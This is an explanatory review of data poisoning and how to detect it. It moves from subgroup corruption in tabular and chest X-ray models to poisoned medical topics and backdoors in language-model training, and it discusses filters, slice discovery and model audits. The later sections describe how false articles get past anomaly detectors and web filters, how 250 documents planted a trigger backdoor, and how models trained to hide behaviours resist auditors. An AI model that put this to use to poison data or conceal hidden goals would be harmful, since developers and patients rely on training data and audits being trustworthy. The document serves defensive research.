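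An audit of many groups can turn up poor results by chance, and a poor result does not prove an attack. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied missed diagnoses in underserved patients using models that nobody had attacked. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (2026) cites a test at a fixed threshold in which performance in detecting fluid around the lungs was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. Conversely, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical case in which a poisoned model misses lung cancers in certain groups, and the cause goes unnoticed for years because doctors mistake the errors for a familiar disparity.

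### Damage outside the usual categories

An audit by age and sex can miss the patients a model fails. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found no disparity by sex or age in its tests on chest X-rays. Yet the models' representations of collapsed lungs depended heavily on whether a chest drain, the usual treatment, was visible. A simple classifier could identify a collapsed lung from the representation in one model, MedGemma-4B, with an AUROC of 0.819, but only 0.631 for patients without a visible drain. These are the patients who may still need treatment, though the comparison included only 92 of them.

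In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's accuracy across recorded categories with its accuracy across clusters of similar images. They trained and tested the model, which detects enlarged hearts, on a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays, using 22,281 of them for testing. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across 17 groups based on recorded information such as age, race and the direction of the X-ray beam, and from 61% to 92% across 15 clusters. In one cluster, associated with men of high body weight, the model found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts.

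That range is wider partly because the method groups images by the model's predictions as well as by appearance, so it can put together images that the model nearly always calls positive. In the cluster with 61% accuracy, the model found 98% of enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of patients without one. AUROC is less sensitive to this effect, and it differed significantly from the rest of the data in only one cluster. A hospital can still use clusters to look for subgroups where the model does poorly when its records lack the relevant category.

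### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices on 7 January 2025. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the draft lists AUROC, sensitivity and specificity among the relevant measures and mentions subgroup analysis as a way to check for bias. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the model finds, so reporting it by age would reveal the underdiagnosis that AUROC did not show in the pneumonia experiment. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* adds that the agency expects developers to validate a device in representative populations and monitor it after release.

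The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, according to *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026). An FDA agenda puts the final version on its "B-list" of planned documents. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

The EU's AI Act sets obligations for high-risk medical AI on data governance, robustness, human oversight and monitoring after release. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that hospitals could partly meet the oversight and monitoring obligations by sending patients from poorly served subgroups to a specialist and tracking the model's errors on these patients separately. Research guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI also stress detailed subgroup analysis.

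Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of FDA-approved AI devices in which fewer than 19% reported on age subgroups, fewer than 4% on race or ethnicity and fewer than 1% on socioeconomic factors. For most of these devices, a hospital may be unable to find out whether the developer tested them on children.

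## Errors that follow a rule in tables, and searches for the damaged subgroup

An audit by age and sex covers only the groups its designers listed. Tables of loans, incomes or patients have many more columns, and errors in these tables often follow a rule that combines several columns. A developer can test in advance which rules would do the most harm, or search for the group on which a trained model performs poorly.

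### How SAVAGE finds a harmful rule

*Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAVAGE, a program that corrupts a clean training table in many ways and reports which corruption harms the trained model most. Most earlier tests of this kind altered values at random or used rules that researchers wrote by hand.

SAVAGE describes possible errors with a dependency graph. For each column, the graph has one node for the true value and another for the recorded value, and it has further nodes for chance. An arrow from "insurance" to "recorded wage" means the risk of an error in the wage column depends on the person's insurance. Another node can determine whether a record enters the table at all, which simulates selection bias.

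A pattern then determines which records the error affects. It is a list of conditions that must all hold:

φ(t) = (l₁ ≤ t₁ ≤ u₁) and (l₂ ≤ t₂ ≤ u₂) and …,

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the record's values in the chosen columns, and l and u are lower and upper limits. In matching records, SAVAGE deletes a value, flips the label or drops the record, with a probability p. In one of the paper's examples, repayment information goes missing with p = 0.95 for minority applicants whom the lender rejected, and for nobody else. Like FeatureMatch, a pattern selects people by recorded attributes.

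The search has two levels. The upper level chooses the columns, and the lower level chooses the limits and the probability:

1. Start with every pattern that uses a single column.
2. For each pattern, try different limits and probabilities. Every trial corrupts the training data, reruns the cleaning and training, and measures the model on clean test data. The program uses earlier results to choose settings that resemble the most harmful ones so far.
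3. Keep the few most harmful patterns and extend each by one more column, in every possible way.
4. Stop when another column no longer increases the damage or the patterns reach a maximum length.

SAVAGE saves time by searching only patterns in which the error depends on both the label and the true value of the corrupted column. In a table of employees, this restriction reduced 5,619 possible graphs to 1,769 and kept the 16 most harmful ones.

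### Damage to cleaning and fairness tools

Zhu and colleagues state that corrupting around 5% of the data can severely harm a model, but most of their results are for larger amounts. When fewer than 10% of the values in one column were missing, the AUROC dropped by more than 0.05 with most of the cleaning tools they tested. At 30%, the drop exceeded 0.15 in most cases. False labels and selectively omitted records did more harm. On the UCI Adult income data, corrupting 15% of the records in either of these ways resulted in an AUROC below 0.6 with every tool, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. At 5%, Diffprep, a tool that adapts its cleaning steps to the model, had the highest AUROC in three of four tests with these two kinds of error.

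The choice of rule made a large difference. On the income data, random gaps in 10% of the records left the AUROC at 0.85, while the gaps that SAVAGE chose reduced it to 0.58. In a table of 905 patients, SAVAGE deleted values for people who had type 2 diabetes, no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. This lowered the model's F1 score from 0.95 to 0.81 at 10% corruption and to 0.36 at 30%. The F1 score combines the share of true cases the model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. An earlier benchmark's rule, which did not use the label, left the F1 score at 0.88 and 0.87 at the same two corruption levels.

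The fairness tests used the income data with 10% corruption. The table gives the F1 score and the gap between groups in the share of high earners that the model recognises. Without corruption, the F1 score was 0.555 for an ordinary model and at least 0.471 with each fairness tool.

| Training method | F1, false labels | Gap, false labels | F1, omitted records | Gap, omitted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
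| No fairness tool | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Reweighing | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Learning Fair Representations | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fair Sampler | 0.20 | 0.06 | – | – |
| Fair Shift | – | – | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Reweighing more than doubled the gap when labels were false. Learning Fair Representations nearly closed the gap, but only because the model identified almost no high earners in any group. A developer who monitored only the gap would therefore have picked the least useful model in the table. Fair Sampler, which is designed for false labels, narrowed the gap but had a lower F1 score than using no tool.

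These are worst cases, because SAVAGE can retrain the model any number of times. It also chooses patterns by their effect on the test data, which can exaggerate the damage when the test set is small. Because it needs clean data to start from, developers can use it to learn which errors to guard against, but not to find errors already in their data.

### False labels outside the damaged subgroup

Zhu and colleagues also compared SAVAGE with the label-flipping attack by Jagielski and colleagues on 20 randomly chosen subgroups of the income data. Both introduced the same number of false labels, but only SAVAGE could put them outside the target subgroup. In more than 90% of cases, SAVAGE lowered the subgroup's AUROC more than twice as much as Jagielski's attack did. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the errors that hurt a subgroup most may lie outside it.

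Suppose an income table contains 20 women and 400 men with doctorates, and the model treats everyone with a doctorate alike. If all 420 are high earners and someone relabels 250 of the men as low earners, about 60% of the doctorate holders have a false label. The model will then predict a low income for the women too, although their labels are all correct. If someone relabelled all 20 women instead, fewer than 5% of the labels would be false, and the model would still predict a high income for everyone with a doctorate.

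An investigator who finds high error in a subgroup and checks only that subgroup's labels would therefore miss the cause. Similarly, in the X-ray attacks, false labels for boys led to missed pneumonia in girls. It makes sense to also check the records that most resemble the damaged subgroup, such as those that share all but one of its attributes.

The size of the difference is less certain than the principle. SAVAGE tested many patterns against each subgroup's AUROC, whereas Jagielski's attack made no such search. Jagielski's attack also gives all its poisoned records the same label, which tends to shift the whole subgroup's scores in one direction. As with the missed pneumonia, such a shift can cause many errors while barely changing the AUROC, so the comparison may understate the damage from flipping labels inside the subgroup.

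### Predictable gaps in census tables

Rule-like errors are also common in data that nobody has attacked. Zhu and colleagues examined 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 columns that contained gaps. For each column, they trained a model to predict from the other columns which values were missing. The predictions had an F1 score above 0.9 for 91% of the columns.

A detector that treated predictable gaps as a sign of tampering would have flagged about 1,000 of these columns. Many of the gaps probably have an ordinary explanation, such as single people skipping a question about a spouse's job. The F1 score can also make gaps look more predictable than they are. If 90% of a column is empty, a model that always predicts "missing" has an F1 score of about 0.95.

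The census result is about gaps in the data, and false labels may be less regular than gaps. But false labels can also follow a rule in data that nobody has poisoned, for example when clinicians test one group less often. In Zhu and colleagues' policing example, the police record crimes only where they patrol, and the errors in their records depend on who the suspect is.

### Searching for a rule that describes the failures

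Developers can use slice discovery, an automated search for groups of similar records on which a finished model does unusually badly. In a table, the search can go through combinations of column values.

Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, describe a search of this kind. It gives each rule the score

score = nᵃ × cᵇ × (AUROC on all records − AUROC on the group),

where n is the number of records in the group and c is the size of its smaller class divided by that of its larger one. The developer chooses a and b. With both set to 0, the search favours tiny groups that look bad by chance. In tests on five datasets, the top five groups then had about 25 records each on average, and only one of the 25 groups passed a significance test.

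SubROC can skip many rules without missing a better one. Suppose a = b = 1, the overall AUROC is 0.9, and a rule selects ten sick patients and many healthy ones. A narrower rule would score highest if it kept all ten sick patients and ten of the healthy ones, and the model ranked every healthy patient above every sick one. Its score would be 20 × 1 × 0.9 = 18. If every group on the current list of results scores more than 18, SubROC can skip all narrower versions of the original rule.

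Siegl and colleagues split each dataset into four equal parts for training, searching, significance testing and final evaluation. To test a group, they compared it with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance, then corrected for the number of groups tested. Of the 100 highest-scoring groups in the income data, 77 passed, although nobody had poisoned the model. On a table of 690 credit applications, the search found 41 groups, and none passed.

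To check that SubROC finds a known weakness, the researchers reversed the order of the model's scores for 54 people in the income data. This lowered the group's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.10. With a and b above 0, SubROC put the group at the top of its list. The basic version missed it, as did searches with two other performance measures.

AUROC is best at measuring damage that reverses the order of the scores. A search that compares AUROC could easily overlook the missed pneumonia cases in the X-ray attacks, so a hospital worried about missed diagnoses should compare false negative rates instead.

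### Searching by similarity

Images have no columns to combine, so other methods search a network's representations. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, look for records that the model gets wrong and that also lie close together. Their method, MCSD, gives each record i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights that maximise

Σ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

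with a limit on the total weight. Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on record i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if record j is among the nearest neighbours of record i and 0 otherwise. The number λ sets how much closeness counts. The records with the highest weights form the slice.

Suppose MCSD can choose five records and λ = 0.2. Five scattered records, each with a loss of 2, score 10 in total. Five records, each with a loss of 1.5 and the other four among its nearest neighbours, score 7.5 + 0.2 × 20 = 11.5. MCSD chooses the second set, which is more likely to have a common cause.

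Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on a benchmark of 886 models with known weak groups, some of which resulted from noisy labels. In the noisy-label tests, about six of the ten records that MCSD ranked highest belonged to the known group, compared with about five for Domino, an earlier method, and four for Spotlight. These tests resemble subgroup poisoning more closely than SubROC's reversed scores do.

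A person still has to work out what the records in a slice have in common. In one test on chest X-rays, a model correctly classified 91% of healthy patients overall but only 63% in the slice that MCSD found. The sample images from that slice all showed the chest from the left side. Nothing suggested an attack, and the camera angle is a more ordinary explanation for the lower accuracy. With fewer or more varied images, the common feature might have been hard to see.

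Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, avoid this problem by choosing the attributes first. They use the image-and-caption model CLIP to tag each image with attributes such as age or clothing colour, then search the tags with SliceLine, a rule-based program for tables. People can understand the resulting groups, but mistakes in the tags make the measured error rates less accurate.

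If the tagging mistakes are unrelated to the tested model's errors, a developer can correct for them. Let e₁ be the error rate among images tagged "child" and e₀ the rate among the rest. Let r₁ and r₀ be the shares of those tags that are right. The error rate for actual children is then

(e₁r₀ − e₀(1 − r₁)) / (r₁ + r₀ − 1).

With e₁ = 42%, e₀ = 12%, r₁ = 0.80 and r₀ = 0.95, the true rate is 50%, so tagging mistakes made the damage look smaller than it was. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that mistakes in tagging and in diagnosis are sometimes related, in which case the formula gives the wrong answer. For example, a badly lit child may be hard both to tag and to diagnose.

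### Why the search needs clean validation labels

Yu and colleagues search a separate validation set because a neural network often fits its training data almost perfectly, which makes its training errors of little use. Poisoning is another reason to use a separate set, because the unpoisoned records in the subgroup may be the ones that look like mistakes in the training data. This problem also affects TRIM.

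False validation labels hide damage from a search just as they hide it from an overall score. Suppose the validation set contains 40 sick children and the poisoned model answers "no finding" for all of them. The measured error rate is 100% if the labels are correct, 25% if somebody has relabelled 30 of the children "no finding", and zero if somebody has relabelled all 40.

A hospital that trusts an older model could instead look for groups where that model often disagrees with the new labels. Such disagreement would point to either false labels or a weakness in the old model, and the hospital could reread some of the scans to find out which.

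### Finding the rest of a subgroup from a few members

Sometimes the first sign of damage is a handful of complaints. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) study how to find the other members of a group from a few known ones. Their method needs the correct task label for every record, a small set of records already marked as inside or outside the group, and a person who can mark more. It trains a classifier on the marked records, asks the person to mark the record the classifier is least certain about, and retrains with the answer included.

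The researchers tested this on internet comments, using representations from the language model Llama 3.1. For a group called "disagree", the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy after a person had judged 250 of 12,504 comments. A simpler classifier using the same representations needed 3,500 judgments to reach 81.0%. Groups with distinctive vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, were easy to learn from a few hundred judgments. For "disagree" and "sad", the simpler classifier improved little with fewer than 1,000 judgments.

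The 85.8% accuracy is the best result from several set-ups, so a developer should expect somewhat less. Accuracy is also a weak measure for a small group. If 5% of the records belong to the group, a classifier that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but identifies none of them.

After a clinic reports a few missed cases, the hospital could use the method to look for a poisoned subgroup by finding similar patients and rereading their scans. The search needs those first cases, and someone has to decide what they have in common. If the reviewers look for "young patients" when the damage affects only young patients with one kind of pneumonia, they will collect many undamaged records.

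### Testing the training labels against suspected rules

Rass and Dallinger (2025), in *Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression*, test the training data directly, without a finished model or verified labels. Their method requires the investigator to write down the suspected patterns before looking at the data, and to define every term in them, such as which salaries count as "low".

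A rule might be "if the patient is young and the fever is high, then pneumonia is unlikely". The program turns each rule j into a function fⱼ(x), which depends on how well the record x fits the rule's conditions and on the outcome the rule predicts. It then fits the labels y with a regression,

y = β₀ + β₁f₁(x) + β₂f₂(x) + … + error,

where each coefficient β shows how much its rule contributes. A penalty on large coefficients, known as LASSO, removes rules that add almost nothing, and a significance test examines the others. The researchers recommend a stricter threshold when the program has generated many rules automatically.

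To find the records behind a suspicious rule, the program computes the rule's share of the prediction for each record:

share of rule j = |βⱼfⱼ(x)| / Σ |βₖfₖ(x)|.

If three rules contribute 3, 1 and 1 to a prediction, the first has a share of 0.6. The program lists the ten records with the highest share for a person to inspect. Rass and Dallinger call this a heuristic with no statistical foundation.

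In an artificial table of salaries, women had less experience and pay depended on experience. The program found the rule "if gender is female then salary is low", but with some penalty settings the pattern appeared only indirectly, through several other rules.

The test on real data shows how easily such rules can mislead. On a well-known dataset of Boston house prices, the default settings produced 433 significant rules, too many to investigate. With simpler settings, one rule linked a high value in column B to very low prices, with p = 0.0245. The dataset defines B as 1,000(b − 0.63)², where b is the proportion of Black residents, so high values belong to towns with few Black residents. Rass and Dallinger took B to be the proportion itself and read the rule as evidence of racial discrimination. The p-value would also be above the corrected threshold if the program had tested three or more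 rules.

Rass and Dallinger did not test the method on an actual attack. Even a correct and significant rule shows only how a group is labeled. If young patients with a high fever are rarely labeled as having pneumonia, a doctor still has to judge whether that is plausible.

### The price of searching many groups

Naming a suspected group in advance makes it much easier to confirm the damage. Suppose a table has ten yes-or-no attributes and a rule may use up to three of them. There are 10 × 2 = 20 rules with one condition, 45 × 4 = 180 with two and 120 × 8 = 960 with three, or 1,160 in all. At the usual 5% threshold, about 58 of these groups would look damaged by chance.

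The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,160 rules, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05 / 1,160 ≈ 0.00004. If a search allows rules of any length, there are 59,048 groups to test, so the threshold is about 0.0000008.

Now suppose the model is normally right for 90% of people, and the validation set contains ten members of a poisoned subgroup. If the model is right about only four of them, the probability of a result at least this bad by chance is

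Σ C(10, i) × 0.9ⁱ × 0.1¹⁰⁻ⁱ for i = 0 to 4, or about 0.00015.

| Right answers | Probability by chance | Group named beforehand | Found among 1,160 rules | Found among 59,048 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 0.00015 | Significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| 3 of 10 | 0.000009 | Significant | Significant | Not significant |
| 8 of 20 | 0.00000006 | Significant | Significant | Significant |

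Four right answers out of ten are strong evidence that a group is damaged if the hospital already suspected it, but the same result is too weak if a search found the group. Eight right answers out of 20 would easily pass the stricter threshold that a search requires, so verifying more records far more than makes up for that threshold. But if the subgroup makes up 0.5% of patients, a random validation set needs about 4,000 verified records to contain 20 of its members.

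The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when many of the rules describe nearly the same people. A developer can also search one half of the validation records and test only the best few candidates on the other half, much as SubROC does. Suppose the subgroup's 20 members split evenly, with four right answers out of ten in each half. The subgroup would probably be among the top five candidates in the first half. The probability of so few right answers by chance in the second half is 0.00015, well below the threshold of 0.01 for testing five groups.

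The test has to be precise enough for the threshold. A comparison with 1,000 random groups, as in SubROC, cannot distinguish a probability of 0.0005 from one of 0.00004. For a threshold of 0.00004, a developer would need at least 23,000 random groups, or an exact calculation like the one above.

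## Poisoned topics in language-model training data

A search for a damaged subgroup in a table can combine columns such as age and income. A language model's training text has no columns, so a subgroup that a person could name is usually a topic, such as vaccines. Most of the text also has no labels, unlike the film reviews that Jagielski and colleagues poisoned. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so a false statement has the same effect as a false label. If enough articles claim that a vaccine causes some illness, the model becomes more likely to complete a sentence about that vaccine with the same claim.

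For a poisoned topic, target damage is the rise in the share of wrong answers to questions about that topic. Measuring it takes more work than with X-rays, because someone has to judge whether a paragraph of advice is correct. Topics also have vague boundaries. For example, a travel guide to Kenya that mentions one vaccine might or might not count as text about vaccines.

### Medical misinformation in the Pile

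Alber and colleagues published the best-known test of a poisoned topic in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a public collection of training text, and trained their own language models on the result. NYU Langone, where the team works, wrongly describes the targets as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. According to Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, the team considered 60 medical topics, which averaged well over 200,000 mentions each.

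Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that in the test with the least poison, the team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. That is 0.001% of the tokens, or about 2,000 articles. According to Kowatek, over 7% of answers were harmful with this amount of misinformation, and over 10% were harmful with ten times as much.

It is less clear how much of that 7% was due to the poison. Futurism and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* both report a 4.8% increase in harmful output, which could mean percentage points or a proportional rise. If it means percentage points, a clean model would give harmful answers about 2% of the time, and a developer could confirm the difference with a few hundred questions. If it means a proportional rise, the clean model's rate would be about 6.7%, and a developer would need around 50,000 answers from each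 model to confirm the difference.

The poison also made up a larger share of its topic than its 0.001% share of all tokens. Suppose the training data had 200,000 honest mentions of vaccines and each of the 2,000 false articles mentioned them five times. The false articles would then add 10,000 mentions, or one for every 20 honest ones. That is a poisoning rate of α = 0.05, thousands of times the poison's share of all tokens but still far below the rates of 0.5 to 2 in the label-flipping attacks.

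The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. Damage confined to one topic hardly changes a score averaged over many, as with overall accuracy on X-rays. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* warns that hospitals may mistake the effects of poisoning for an attack on the running system. They would then look for tampering in users' questions instead of the training data.

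Having experts read the training data first is impractical. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about five million hours to read 100 billion tokens.

### Three detectors and a language-model judge

Fine-tuning data is easier to screen, because a developer may have only a few thousand examples. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested whether automatic methods can find poisoned examples contributed by users. Their attacker wanted the model to leak other users' questions, not to fail on a topic, but the test is still relevant to poisoned topics because the poisoned examples were fluent and on the expected subject.

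The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones from a mathematics dataset. Three anomaly detectors, CVDD, DATE and SIK, scored how unusual each example's text was, using its instruction, its response or both together. The researchers flagged the most unusual 2%, the true share of poisoned examples. They also used a language model to assess each example for relevance, safety, privacy and similar qualities.

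They rated each method by its F1 score, the measure used in the SAVAGE tests. Here it combines precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, with recall, the share of poisoned examples that the method flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Flagging all 5,140 examples would give a recall of 1 but a precision of about 0.02, so F1 would be about 0.04.

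| Method | F1, instructions | F1, responses | F1, both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Language-model judge | – | – | 0.024 |

Furukawa and Oprea write that most settings found no poison, but their results show this for only five of the ten. Another three did no better than flagging everything.

The best setting, CVDD on responses, had a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388. These figures are consistent with 103 flagged examples, 38 of them poisoned, out of 98 poisoned examples that remained after the researchers removed duplicates. Deleting the flagged examples would leave 60 poisoned ones in the data, and in several of the researchers' tests 50 were about as effective as 100 or 200. But more than a third of the flagged examples were poisoned, so someone who reread all 103 would see more than enough to recognize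 an attack. It is hard to know which setting to use, since CVDD found no poisoned examples when run on instructions instead of responses.

The judge's figures imply that it flagged about 235 examples, four of them poisoned. A random sample of 235 would have included four or five poisoned examples. The judge's criteria were about whether an example was appropriate for training, and most of the poisoned examples were appropriate when considered individually.

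### Why false text looks normal

Anomaly detectors look for unusual wording, so they can miss a false article that is worded like an accurate one. Suppose a language model has an average loss of 3 per token on accurate medical articles, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between articles. A false article of 500 tokens contains ten tokens that contradict the facts, each with a loss of 8 instead of 3. They raise the article's average loss by 10 × 5 / 500 = 0.1, which is a third of the standard deviation. A few rare drug names in an accurate article could raise its loss by the same amount.

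Representations may also fail to separate true claims from false ones. "The vaccine is safe in pregnancy" and "the vaccine is unsafe in pregnancy" have the same subject and style and nearly the same words, so their representations may lie close together.

Comparing the claims themselves might work better. At α = 0.05, honest statements about vaccines greatly outnumber false ones, so a vote among statements on the same point would usually favour the truth. The vote could fail on a narrow point that few honest articles discuss, such as the side effects of a new vaccine, just as the neighbour vote fails in a small subgroup.

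Developers already filter web text before pretraining, but mainly to remove pages that are badly written, repetitive or in the wrong language. Graf and colleagues put slanted text about companies into copies of web pages and ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The slant made little difference to the filters, which kept 5.5% of these pages and 7.2% of pages with their original comments.

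Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In the same work, rewriting removed the signal of cruder poison, such as repeated instructions, but preserved about two thirds of the slanted claims, because a faithful rewrite keeps a text's meaning, including its false statements.

### Finding 250 documents among 100 million

An attack on pretraining can succeed with very few documents. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tested, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

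This attack planted a backdoor rather than poisoning a topic. The models produced gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. Clean documents would hardly ever contain the phrase, so the model could learn little from them about what should follow it. A topic such as vaccines, by contrast, has many clean documents that contradict the false ones, and a larger clean dataset usually contains more of them.

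It is therefore uncertain whether a topic attack needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the data. Alber and colleagues assumed a fixed share when they estimated that poisoning a dataset of two trillion tokens would take 40,000 false articles, 20 times as many as in their test with 100 billion tokens. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the share mattered more than the number when they fine-tuned models on data that gave the models a hidden preference. 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000.

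The number 250 is still useful for working out what a filter would have to achieve. Suppose a collection of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones. A filter catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean documents:

poisoned documents flagged = 0.9 × 250 = 225

clean documents flagged = 0.001 × 99,999,750 ≈ 100,000.

Only about one in 445 flagged documents is poisoned. Checking every flagged document would take about 3,300 hours at two minutes each, and the person checking would have to recognise a false claim on any subject.

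Deleting all the flagged documents might be the better choice. It would remove about 0.1% of the data and leave 25 poisoned documents, when even 100 were too few to create the backdoor. But the detectors in the crowdsourcing test were much less accurate than this imaginary filter. At its best, CVDD caught 39% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the clean ones. At those rates it would catch 97 of the 250 poisoned documents and flag about 1.3 million clean ones.

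Knowing the topic makes the search far easier. Suppose 100,000 of the documents are about vaccines, including all 250 poisoned ones. If the imaginary filter searched only those, it would flag the same 225 poisoned documents but only about 100 clean ones, so roughly 69% of the flagged documents would be poisoned.

The poison may also have no visible topic. Draganov and colleagues found that none of eleven dataset-level defences reliably stopped such an attack. They recommend combining checks on the data with records of where the data came from and audits of the trained model.

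### Tracing text to its source

As in the earlier example of the clinics, provenance can narrow a search without any judgement about what a document says. Graf and colleagues propose three provenance checks for web text:

- Separate the main text of a page from what visitors have posted, and filter the visitors' text more strictly or leave it out.
- Give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.
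- Compare copies of the same page from different dates, and treat newly posted text as higher risk.

Visitors' comments appeared on 3.4% of about 182,000 sampled pages. If all the poison in the example were on such pages, the hypothetical filter would need to examine only 3.4 million documents. It would wrongly flag about 3,400 documents instead of 100,000, and about 6% of the flagged documents would be poisoned instead of 0.2%.

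Graf and colleagues did not test these checks. Leaving out visitors' posts could also remove useful text, such as patients' accounts of a rare side effect. Checking provenance doesn't help against false claims in a source the developer trusts, including honest mistakes in an outdated medical textbook.

### Auditing the trained model

An audit looks for the changed behaviour itself, which may be noticeable even if only a few documents caused it. Testing every topic by hand would take too long, so researchers have started to use language models as auditors.

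In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to test such auditors. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and the researchers trained the models not to admit to it. The auditor, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

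The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, a helper model wrote the openings of many texts, and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the models' internal calculations were less useful overall.

Success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. For models trained on documents describing the behaviour, the best tool had success rates of 82.6% and 86.6%, depending on how the researchers had trained the models not to confess. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. Poisoned pretraining text resembles the documents more than the conversations, which is encouraging. However, unlike the documents, false articles about vaccines would not discuss the model itself.

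A behaviour that shows up in many answers is also easier to find. Through chat alone, the auditor identified a preference for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. False beliefs about one vaccine might never come up unless the auditor asked about vaccination.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the auditor only on models with hidden behaviors, so they did not measure how often it would raise false alarms on clean models. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) measured both detections and false alarms. Its auditor could inspect the fine-tuning data, question the models, and use several other tools. It detected 56.2% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%. It detected 23.1% when it could only view the data and 1.4% when it could only question the models.

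Those rates would produce many false alarms if attacks were rare. If 100 of 10,000 fine-tuned models were malicious, the auditor would flag about 56 of them, along with 99 harmless models. A developer could investigate the 155 flagged models more closely, but could not treat a flag as proof.

Asking a model simple questions can sometimes reveal poisoning. Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models questions such as what their favourite thing was and had another model judge the answers. The judge found something wrong in every test of models whose hidden preference needed no trigger, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. The method worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing program, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

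*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way for auditors to ask fewer questions. The auditor retrains a small part of the model on a fixed set of prompts and answers, which can bring hidden behaviour to the surface. The auditor does not need to know what normally triggers the behaviour, and the prompts need not closely match the trigger, so the method could suit a developer who does not know which topic to test. The evidence comes from controlled settings, and the researchers have not yet compared the method with other audits.

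After an audit finds bad behaviour, the developer still has to find the records that caused it. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) estimates how strongly each training record influenced a model that summarises text. It then reverses the effect of the suspicious records with training steps in the opposite direction. The method assumes that poisoned records have an unusually strong influence. That may be true when only a few records cause the change, but 2,000 false articles could change a model together even if each had only a small effect. An accurate article on a rare disease might also have a strong influence, because the model has little else on the subject to learn from.

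### Checking answers against verified facts

Alber and colleagues screened the model's answers instead of its training data. Their program compares the claims in an answer with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relations between medical concepts, such as which drug treats which disease. It flags claims that the graph does not support.

The check caught 91.9% of harmful output, with an F1 score of 85.7%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a precision of 81.3%, but the precision calculated from the other two figures is about 80.3%.

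Precision would probably be lower in everyday use, where most answers are harmless. If half the passages in the test were harmful, the error rates imply that the check wrongly flags about 23% of harmless passages. At that rate, if a model gave 70 harmful answers in 1,000, the check would catch 64 of the 70 but also flag about 210 harmless answers. Somebody would then have to review or withhold more than a quarter of all answers.

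The check needs no access to the training data, and it works the same whether a false claim came from an attacker or an outdated textbook. It depends on the graph being correct and up to date, since a true claim about a new drug may have no matching entry. It also works only for topics with verifiable facts, so it can't assess a preference between Boeing and Airbus, the kind that Graf and colleagues planted.

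A developer could also count the flags by topic. If the check flags 8% of answers about vaccines in one version of a model and 20% in the next, while the rate for other topics stays the same, the developer knows which topic to investigate. Medical experts could then identify false claims in the vaccine answers and search the new training data for them.
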